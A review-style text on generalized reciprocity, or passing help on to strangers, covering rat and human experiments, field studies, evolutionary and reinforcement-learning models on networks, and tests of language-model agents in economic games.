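Rats can follow generalized reciprocity too. In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats* (2007), Rutte and Taborsky tested 19 females that had learned to pull a stick to deliver an oat flake to a rat in the next compartment. The rat that pulled got nothing. Each rat went through two treatments, and in each she met three unfamiliar partners over five days. In one treatment all the partners pulled for her, and in the other none did. After the sessions without help, the experimenter gave her the same amount of food. The day after each treatment, she could pull for a new partner.

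Rats pulled a median of 0.86 times per minute after receiving help and 0.71 after receiving none, a difference of 21%. Rats alone in the cage pulled 0.29 times per minute. Rats therefore showed about three quarters of the increase over pulling alone even when they had received no help. The rats had spent eight weeks taking turns with a littermate before the experiment, which may have strengthened the link between receiving help and giving it.

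In a follow-up, rats were 51% more likely to help a partner that had helped them than to help a stranger after others had helped them. *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor and benefit* (2012) confirmed that rats pass help on and found that they pulled less often as pulling became harder.

The rule does not seem to apply to all rats. According to *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats* (2023), several studies have found generalized reciprocity in females, while males returned help only to the rat that had helped them. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (2026) describes the same sex difference in rats.

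### Is the response strong enough to pay?

Dividing the extra help given by the extra help received makes these experiments roughly comparable. The table gives this ratio, calculated from the published results.

| Experiment | Extra help given per extra unit received |
|---|---|
| Horita and colleagues, pay-it-forward game, all rounds | 0 |
| Sun and colleagues, division chosen by a computer | 0.05 |
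| Rutte and Taborsky, female rats | About 0.13 |
| Fowler and Christakis | 0.19 by each of three group members |
| Sun and colleagues, division chosen by a person | 0.32 |

Reciprocators in the models respond much more strongly. For passers-on with p = 0.8, who never start chains of help, the ratio is 0.8.

The ratio also determines whether a giver is likely to benefit from giving. In a one-way ring of three, two other people must respond before the giver gets anything back. If both respond at 0.32, the highest value in the table, the giver gets back about 0.32², or 10%, of the help given. The benefit would have to be about ten times the cost for the giver to break even.

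In a group of 19 with b/c = 2, as in Horita and colleagues' experiment, a gift that passed through all 18 other people would repay its giver only if each person's response were at least 0.96. People may respond more strongly in small groups where they expect help to return, so these figures apply only to responses as weak as those in the table.

### Passing on harm

People also pass on bad treatment. In *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* (2023), Umetani, Yamamoto and colleagues gave 437 people 100 yen each and told them that another player had taken all, half or none of it. Each person could then take money from a third player. People took about as much as they had lost.

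Whether the first player or something like a roulette wheel had determined the amount made no detectable difference overall. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that people responded only to treatment that another person had chosen. Umetani and colleagues suggest that people who suffer a loss try to recover it from anyone they can, even if nobody meant to harm them.

People may also pass on harm more fully than generosity. Umetani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one person divided $6 with another, who then divided a new $6 with a third. People who had received nothing divided the new money greedily, but those who had received the whole $6 gave away only half.

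In many of the models, defecting hurts the defector because refusals spread back to them. Umetani and colleagues' result does not show that refusals spread this way, because taking someone's money is different from declining to help. In Horita and colleagues' pay-it-forward game, people who had just been refused help gave it as often, on average, as people who had just received it.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

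van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested both indirect forms of reciprocity in an online community whose members provide a free service to travellers. They sent 189 requests from invented profiles that differed in whether the traveller had provided the service to others. Members immediately accepted 28.1% of requests from travellers who had helped others and 12.9% of requests from those who had not. This is evidence of reputation-based reciprocity.

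To test for generalized reciprocity, the researchers checked whether members who had received the service more often were more likely to help. They found no such effect, and in one analysis these members seemed slightly less willing. This test is much weaker than the one for reputation because the researchers could not randomly assign members to receive help. They used the references on members' profiles to estimate how much help each had received, and members with many such references may simply prefer travelling to hosting.

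In the randomized trial *Pay-it-forward intervention increased pneumococcal vaccine uptake among older adults in China* (2026), older people received support for a vaccination and could then donate money or write an encouraging message for others. This arrangement increased vaccine uptake, but participants donated less often and gave less than those in earlier studies. The higher uptake shows that the offer persuaded people to accept help. To test whether it also made them more generous, researchers would need to ask for donations from similar people who had received no help.

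## Checking whether learning agents adopt the rule

People and rats sometimes pass help on, but the experiments did not test whether they had learned to do so because it benefited them. Simulations can test whether agents learn to pass help on by letting them revise their behaviour in response to payoffs. Generalized reciprocity requires agents to respond to how strangers treated them, but agents in most of these simulations respond to a partner's identity or reputation and cannot do this.

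### A choice between three forms of reciprocity

Pal and colleagues let players decide how much weight to give each form of reciprocity. Players meet repeatedly in random pairs. Each player regards every other player as good or bad, and helps only those it regards as good. A player's strategy consists of five probabilities.

| Symbol | Probability that the player |
|---|---|
| y | Regards someone as good before it has any information |
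| p | Regards someone as good after an act of help |
| q | Regards someone as good after a refusal |
| λ | Revises its view of someone after seeing how they treated a third party |
| γ | Revises its view of everyone else after its own partner helps or refuses |

If λ and γ are both 0, the player uses only direct reciprocity. If λ = 1 and γ = 0, it uses reputation. If λ = 0 and γ = 1, it treats its next partner according to what its last partner did, which is generalized reciprocity. The players can therefore use this anonymous rule and compare it with the alternatives.

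All three forms can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium. Direct and generalized reciprocity both require the chance that a pair will meet again to exceed c/b. If observers misread an act with probability e, reputation-based reciprocity requires this chance to exceed

c / [b + (N − 2)((1 − 2e)b − c)].

A player loses more by refusing here because everyone sees the refusal, so the requirement falls as the population grows. The table applies Pal and colleagues' formulas to 50 players with b = 3 and c = 1. The last column assumes a 99% chance of meeting again.

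| Form of reciprocity | Chance of meeting again needed | Refusals that players can safely answer with help |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33% | 66% |
| Generalized | 33% | 4% |
| Reputation-based, no errors | 1% | 67% |
| Reputation-based, 10% errors | 1.4% | 59% |
| Reputation-based, 30% errors | 8% | 19% |

Players using reputation lose their advantage over those using generalized reciprocity only when observers misread more than a third of what they see. Mixtures of the three forms of reciprocity can also sustain cooperation, but players must forgive less as they rely more on generalized reciprocity.

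### How imitation erodes cooperation

Pal and colleagues then let players change their strategies, with b = 5 and c = 1. A player compares its average payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model. The player copies the role model with a probability of 50% if they earn the same, and 73% if the role model earns 0.1 more.

When players could choose between direct and reputation-based reciprocity, cooperation was common in long games. Adding generalized reciprocity as a third option reduced cooperation under most of the conditions tested. In one long game with few observation errors, players used the three forms about equally often, but rarely cooperated when they used generalized reciprocity. Cooperation broke down in three steps:

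1. Everyone helps everyone through direct reciprocity. A newcomer that always helps, but would respond to a refusal through generalized reciprocity, earns the same as the others because nobody refuses. By chance alone, its strategy has a 1 in 50 probability of taking over.
2. Defectors invade the population of reciprocators. A reciprocator that meets a defector usually takes the refusal out on somebody else, so the defector loses little.
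3. Once defection is common, selection strongly favours generalized reciprocity, and the population seldom returns to cooperation of any kind.

Forgiveness makes the second step easier. Pal and colleagues tested a strategy that nearly always answers help with help and also helps after half of all refusals. In a very long game with these payoffs, players using direct reciprocity can safely forgive up to 80% of refusals, so this strategy is well within the limit. Under generalized reciprocity, the limit is about 7.5%, and almost any new strategy soon replaced the forgiving one.

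In other simulations, players sometimes adopted a random strategy instead of copying anyone. When about one update in ten was random, most players in long games settled on direct reciprocity, and cooperation was stable. When random updates were much more or much less frequent, all three forms of reciprocity were about equally common, and players cooperated only about half the time.

A likely reason is that random strategies ensure that some players always refuse to help. Direct and generalized reciprocity then no longer earn the same payoff. A player using direct reciprocity withholds help only from those who refused to help them, whereas one using generalized reciprocity also withholds help from players who would have cooperated.

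These results appear to contradict Nowak and Roch, who found that passing help on spreads alongside direct reciprocity. Pal and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models treat direct reciprocity. In Nowak and Roch's model, direct reciprocity only adds a possible reward for giving, since a recipient may return the help at once. In Pal and colleagues' model, players must choose between trusting their experience with one partner and trusting their experience with people in general.

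Researchers often argue that generalized reciprocity could evolve because it takes little memory. Pal and colleagues do not reduce players' payoffs for using memory, but they expect that doing so would increase defection by pushing players away from the forms of generalized reciprocity that work better. They suggest that people pass help on for reasons other than material payoff, and cite a neurological study that linked the behaviour to empathy.

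### When the reward comes back through strangers

Pal and colleagues' players see what others earn. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from its own rewards. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the total future reward from taking action a after observing o. When the agent receives a reward r and makes a new observation o′, it updates the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + w · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)].

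α controls how far the estimate moves, and w is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards just as the continuation probability does. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. If several agents learn at once, each agent's rewards also depend on the others' changing behaviour.

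Learning to pass help on is hard because the cost comes immediately and the benefit comes late. Suppose 20 reciprocators can all help one another, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.95, and one favour per agent is in circulation. By the return-time condition, a favour has a 50% chance of returning in time, so giving it brings an expected gain of 0.5. But it takes 20 steps on average to return, and by then the agent has received about 20 favours and can't tell which of them was its own.

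A result from Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, makes the difficulty more precise. They show that a set of behaviours is stable under Q-learning if, for every agent and every observation, the prescribed action has the highest expected return. The expected return is

(average immediate reward) + w × (average value of the next observation).

The same test applies to actor–critic learning, in which an agent stores its policy separately from its estimates of value.

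The test from Geng and colleagues can be applied to generalized reciprocity, though they do not examine it. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, both decide at the same time, and each observes only whether its last partner helped. An agent's next observation then depends on its partner's choice, not its own, so helping lowers its payoff by c without changing what it observes next. Refusing therefore has the higher estimated value at every w, and "help if helped" fails the test no matter how much agents care about the future.

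Full cooperation can still be an equilibrium in such a population. The agent would lose future help by refusing, but nothing it observes links that loss to the refusal. If it also remembered its own last action, it could notice a return on the next step, but only if it met the same partner again, which happens one time in 19 in a population of 20.

Learners discover that helping brings a return much more easily when the return comes directly from the agent they helped. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024), Q-learners had up to four neighbours that played tit-for-tat. They preferred to defect when they had no such neighbours and always preferred to cooperate when they had two or more. Tit-for-tat is direct reciprocity, so the result does not cover help that returns through strangers.

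*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that even a reputation system did not by itself lead learners to cooperate, but they did cooperate when the researchers added intrinsic rewards. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents learned to always defect when they met at random, but learned tit-for-tat when they could choose their partners.

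*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared identifiable and anonymous players in a public goods game called Clean Up. Groups of people cooperated when they could identify one another and track reputations, and failed to organize when they were anonymous. Learning agents with a built-in motivation to care about reputation showed the same difference. Anonymous players could still respond to how much others were contributing, but they did not cooperate successfully.

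### How much agents must care about the future

Geng and colleagues applied their test to other ways of sustaining cooperation. For direct reciprocity, the most robust strategy was "win-stay, lose-shift". An agent using it helps if both players made the same choice last time and refuses otherwise.

| Source of cooperation | What an agent observes | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | Both players' last actions | w > c/(b − c) | With b = 3 and c = 1, w > 0.5 |
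| Reputation-based reciprocity | The partner's reputation, with probability q | wq > c/b | With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.9, w > 0.37 |
| A shared environment, two players | Whether the environment is productive or degraded | w > c/(b₁ − b₂) | If degradation lowers b from 5 to 2 and c = 1, w > 0.33 |

In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.999, agents that began by defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift. In the reputation model, they learned to help only partners with good reputations. Tit-for-tat was not stable. An agent whose partner plays it does best by always helping if w is above c/b and by never helping otherwise, so the agent has no reason to play tit-for-tat. In a group of two, generalized reciprocity is the same rule as tit-for-tat, so it is unstable for the same reason.

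The shared environment is the closest of these cases to generalized reciprocity, because agents need no information about one another. Any refusal degrades the environment at the next step and mutual help restores it, so an agent can immediately observe a consequence of its own action. In a chain of help, the consequences occur in interactions between strangers, which the agent doesn't see. However, agents in this model respond to the state of the environment rather than to being helped.

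The connection between action and consequence weakens in larger groups. Geng and colleagues also studied public goods games in groups of k agents on a network, where contributions grow by a factor r₁ in a good environment and r₂ in a degraded one. The more agents refuse, the more likely the environment is to degrade, and it recovers only if everyone contributes. Full contribution is stable if

k < r₁ + w(r₁ − r₂),

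provided that w(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1. With r₁ = 2.8, r₂ = 1.2 and w = 0.999, groups of up to four can sustain it. The number of groups each agent belongs to does not enter the condition.

Learners can also appear to cooperate when no mechanism supports it. In a donation game without reciprocity, Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners could settle into frequent cooperation if they began with optimistic estimates and took random actions less often than

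1 − √(c/b).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 42%, far above the exploration rates researchers normally use. At those rates, agents refuse to help too rarely to learn that refusing earns a higher reward. Researchers who see learners apparently passing help on should therefore check whether the behaviour persists with more exploration.

### How networks affect learners

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) had 32 learning agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma on networks with b/c = 5. Each agent used deep Q-learning, in which a small neural network estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 5% random actions. It played against randomly chosen neighbours and observed only the opponent's previous action. It never observed how its previous partners had treated it, except through its rewards.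 The agents could therefore learn direct or reputation-based reciprocity, but not generalized reciprocity.

Son and colleagues generated 100 networks of each of three types and ran the game for 100,000 rounds on each network. They measured the share of interactions near the end in which both agents defected, and compared it with the average path length, which is the average number of links on the shortest route between two agents.

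| Network | What varied | Mutual defection with long paths | Mutual defection with short paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance of a link between two agents, from 10% to 100% | Varied | Above 80% for paths under 2.5, with one exception |
| Rewired lattice | Share of links moved, with four neighbours per agent on average | Below 60% for paths over 3.5 | Above 90% for paths under 3 |
| Scale-free | Links added by each new agent, from one to four | No more than 60% for paths over 3 | Often above 80% for paths under 2.5 |

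They give separate explanations for the effects of the number of neighbours and the path length. Against a fixed opponent that answers defection with defection, cooperating is the better choice whenever the discount factor is above c/b, which is 0.2 here. An agent with many neighbours keeps meeting opponents with different strategies, so the next opponent may not respond to what the agent just did, which has much the same effect as a lower discount factor. Short paths let defection spread through the population in fewer steps.

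The rewired lattices give the clearest evidence about path length, because the average number of neighbours stayed at four. But moving links also reduces clustering, so the experiment does not show that path length alone was responsible.

Having few neighbours helped these learners, as it helps imitators in most of the models in earlier sections. Moving links at random hurt both learners and imitators.

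Hubs let imitators take up generous cooperation at a b/c only slightly above 1, but Son and colleagues' learning agents usually ended in widespread mutual defection on their densest scale-free networks, with an average of about seven neighbours and a b/c of 5. Agents that see only their own rewards cannot copy successful hubs, and this copying is what favoured reciprocators under imitation. The comparison is rough because Son and colleagues' networks were much smaller and their agents did not use generalized reciprocity.

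| Network feature | Generalized reciprocity under imitation | Other reciprocity under reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Few neighbours | Usually helps | Helps in Son and colleagues' study; speeds up learning in Geng and colleagues' study |
| Random links in place of local ones | Harm | Harm |
| Hubs | Help if agents copy the highest total payoff | No clear benefit |

Geng and colleagues explain the advantage of few neighbours differently. Agents in sparse networks have fewer interactions between updates, so their estimates fluctuate more. When defection and cooperation are both stable, these fluctuations help agents escape from defection. In their model, having few neighbours therefore helps by speeding up this escape rather than through clusters of cooperators.

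*Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) examines learning agents on networks with hubs. The agents kept separate estimates for each neighbour and could replace neighbours who exploited them. Cooperation increased when agents were free to rewire, but the study cannot isolate the effect of hubs because every network had them. The agents also relied on knowing who each neighbour was, which generalized reciprocity does not require.

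More information about partners does not always help learners. In another experiment by Son and colleagues, agents chose their partners. Mutual cooperation fell below 30% when agents saw an opponent's identity and last action. It rose above 50% when they saw the identity and the last five or ten actions, and was then no longer clearly different from the level without identities. Son and colleagues explain that a defector needs to learn about only one victim, while a popular cooperator must learn to retaliate against many defectors. Anonymity can therefore protect cooperators, but in this experiment they could still see how their opponents had behaved.

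### Building reciprocity into a learner

Designers can build reciprocity into an agent instead of waiting for it to emerge. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), agents with built-in reciprocity learned alongside selfish ones and improved the group's results in two-player and five-player games. The reciprocating agents responded to the behaviour of the players they were with, so the study did not test whether agents pass help on to strangers.

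A more recent method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, combines a willingness to cooperate with a way of punishing defection. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed it for two players. The agent sees both players' actions but only its own rewards. It works as follows:

1. The agent learns to predict how the other player will respond to each of its possible actions.
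2. It estimates the other player's payoff by imagining itself in that player's position. It uses its own value estimates for this, with the two actions swapped.
3. It learns a cooperative policy by adding a multiple of this estimate to its own expected payoff, and a punishing policy by subtracting it.
4. It starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a score of how far the other player falls short of what a cooperator would do.
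5. If the score passes a threshold, the agent punishes for a fixed number of steps, resets the score and cooperates again.

If d is the latest shortfall, the score G changes by the rule

G ← max(0, G + d).

Better behaviour than expected can therefore cancel earlier shortfalls, but it cannot build up credit for later defections.

Morri and colleagues tested the agent against PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learned to defect when it played against itself. Without the punishing policy, the agent was easy to exploit. It earned 0.7 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while PPO earned 3.7. While the agent was still learning both policies, it led PPO to cooperate. The table gives the two players' combined payoffs.

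| Game | Two PPO agents | Agent that can punish, with PPO | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus, so each has a reason to undercut the other.

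Punishment was less useful in a small version of Clean Up, where two players had to divide the work of cleaning a river and collecting apples. When a PPO agent played with an agent that only cooperated, their combined payoff averaged 18. It averaged 16 when the partner could also punish, though results varied widely between runs in both cases. Two PPO agents averaged 14. The agent that could punish tried to disable the other player about 60,000 times during training, compared with about 11,000 when two cooperative agents played each other.

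This is direct reciprocity, and Morri and colleagues restricted it to two players partly because it is then obvious who defected. An agent could apply the scoring rule without identifying its partners by adding up shortfalls from every stranger it met, much as the state-based rule adds up gains and losses. But it would then punish whoever it met next, so the defector would have much less reason to change.

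### Tracing an action through other agents

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, address the credit problem directly, though for reputation-based reciprocity. In their donation game, the recipient rates the donor after each encounter, and later donors see the rating. An action can therefore affect future rewards through many other agents, a difficulty they call the influence attribution problem. Standard methods estimate these effects from the rewards that happen to follow an action. Lin and colleagues calculate them in four steps:

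1. The learner plays a batch of games and records how others donate and rate.
2. It fits a model of each opponent's behaviour to these public observations.
3. It replays the encounters with the fitted models in place of the opponents.
4. It works out how a small change in its own policy would alter every later rating and donation, and changes its policy in the direction that raises its total reward.

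The fourth step adds up every route by which one agent's reputation can affect another's:

influence of i on j = direct influence of i on j + Σ (influence of i on k × direct influence of k on j).

The sum runs over all other agents k. It resembles the sum over return routes in the best-reply analysis, but reputations travel along the routes instead of favours.

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on one learner and two opponents with fixed rules. One opponent never helped, and the other helped more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good. The learner chose both its donations and its ratings, and it reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Standard methods learned policies that ignored reputation, and the policies shown in detail donated almost nothing. In a simpler task with up to 30 agents, where the learner chose only its donations, the method still reached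 93 to 95% of the reference payoff.

Some of this success came from direct reciprocity. When each pair could meet only once, the payoff fell from 99% to 79% of the reference. The learner still varied its donations with its partners' reputations, but its ratings no longer varied.

The method teaches an agent to respond well to a population, which may not mean cooperating. In a Prisoner's Dilemma version, the learner defected against partners with good reputations when this brought a higher payoff. Because the opponents' rules were fixed, the tests do not show whether cooperation would survive if everyone used the method.

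Applying the method to generalized reciprocity would require a different model of the opponents. An agent's willingness to help would depend on how others had recently treated it, which the learner usually could not see. The calculation relies on information from public ratings, which generalized reciprocity is supposed to work without.

Other recent methods also depend on reputation. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, have agents learn how to judge others as well as how to treat them. They designed the method to cope with delayed, noisy feedback, and found that shared standards of judgement and cooperation emerged together. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, found that changing how far agents' opinions of one another could spread affected cooperation. Agents in that model also receive rewards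 that depend on their reputations, so the help they receive is not their only incentive to cooperate.

### Language models that pass help on

Large language models learn behaviour from human text, so they may pass help on without having discovered through play that it benefits them. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, tested eight models, all now several generations old, on standard economic games. Most did not act purely out of self-interest, and their choices were consistent with both direct and indirect reciprocity. According to *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), GPT-4 showed both generalized and reputation-based reciprocity in these tests. This is the most direct evidence that a language model passes help on, but the tests covered only single choices, so they do not show whether the behaviour would last in a population that includes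 defectors.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* tested cooperation based on reputation. Agents in a donation game saw what the recipient had given in earlier encounters, and the more successful half of each generation survived into the next. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied cooperation through gossip about what others had done. Neither paper tested whether agents would help a stranger simply because they had been helped themselves.

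A study by Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, comes closer. They compared otherwise identical simulations with and without an extra sentence in the language-model agents' instructions. One simulation modeled the cascades of cooperation that Fowler and Christakis had reported in humans, in which generosity spreads as people change groups. Agents could see what their partners contributed and then be more or less generous to new partners, so they could follow the anonymous rule.

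Some instructions changed contributions in the first period, before agents had seen what anyone else did, so passing help on cannot explain the change. These instructions made agents more or less generous from the start, which a researcher who looked only at total contributions could have mistaken for a cascade. The simulation also tests only what happens when agents are given a rule, not whether they would choose it themselves.

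Language models may respond less to their partners than people do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and language-model agents in a foraging task, where each first chose alone how much risk to take and then worked with a partner. In both groups, the more cautious partner became bolder and the bolder one more cautious. But the measure of reciprocity was −0.147 ± 0.023 for people and −0.016 ± 0.010 for the agents, and the agents' value is too small to distinguish from zero. Each agent had one known partner throughout, so the task tested direct reciprocity and involved no help to strangers.
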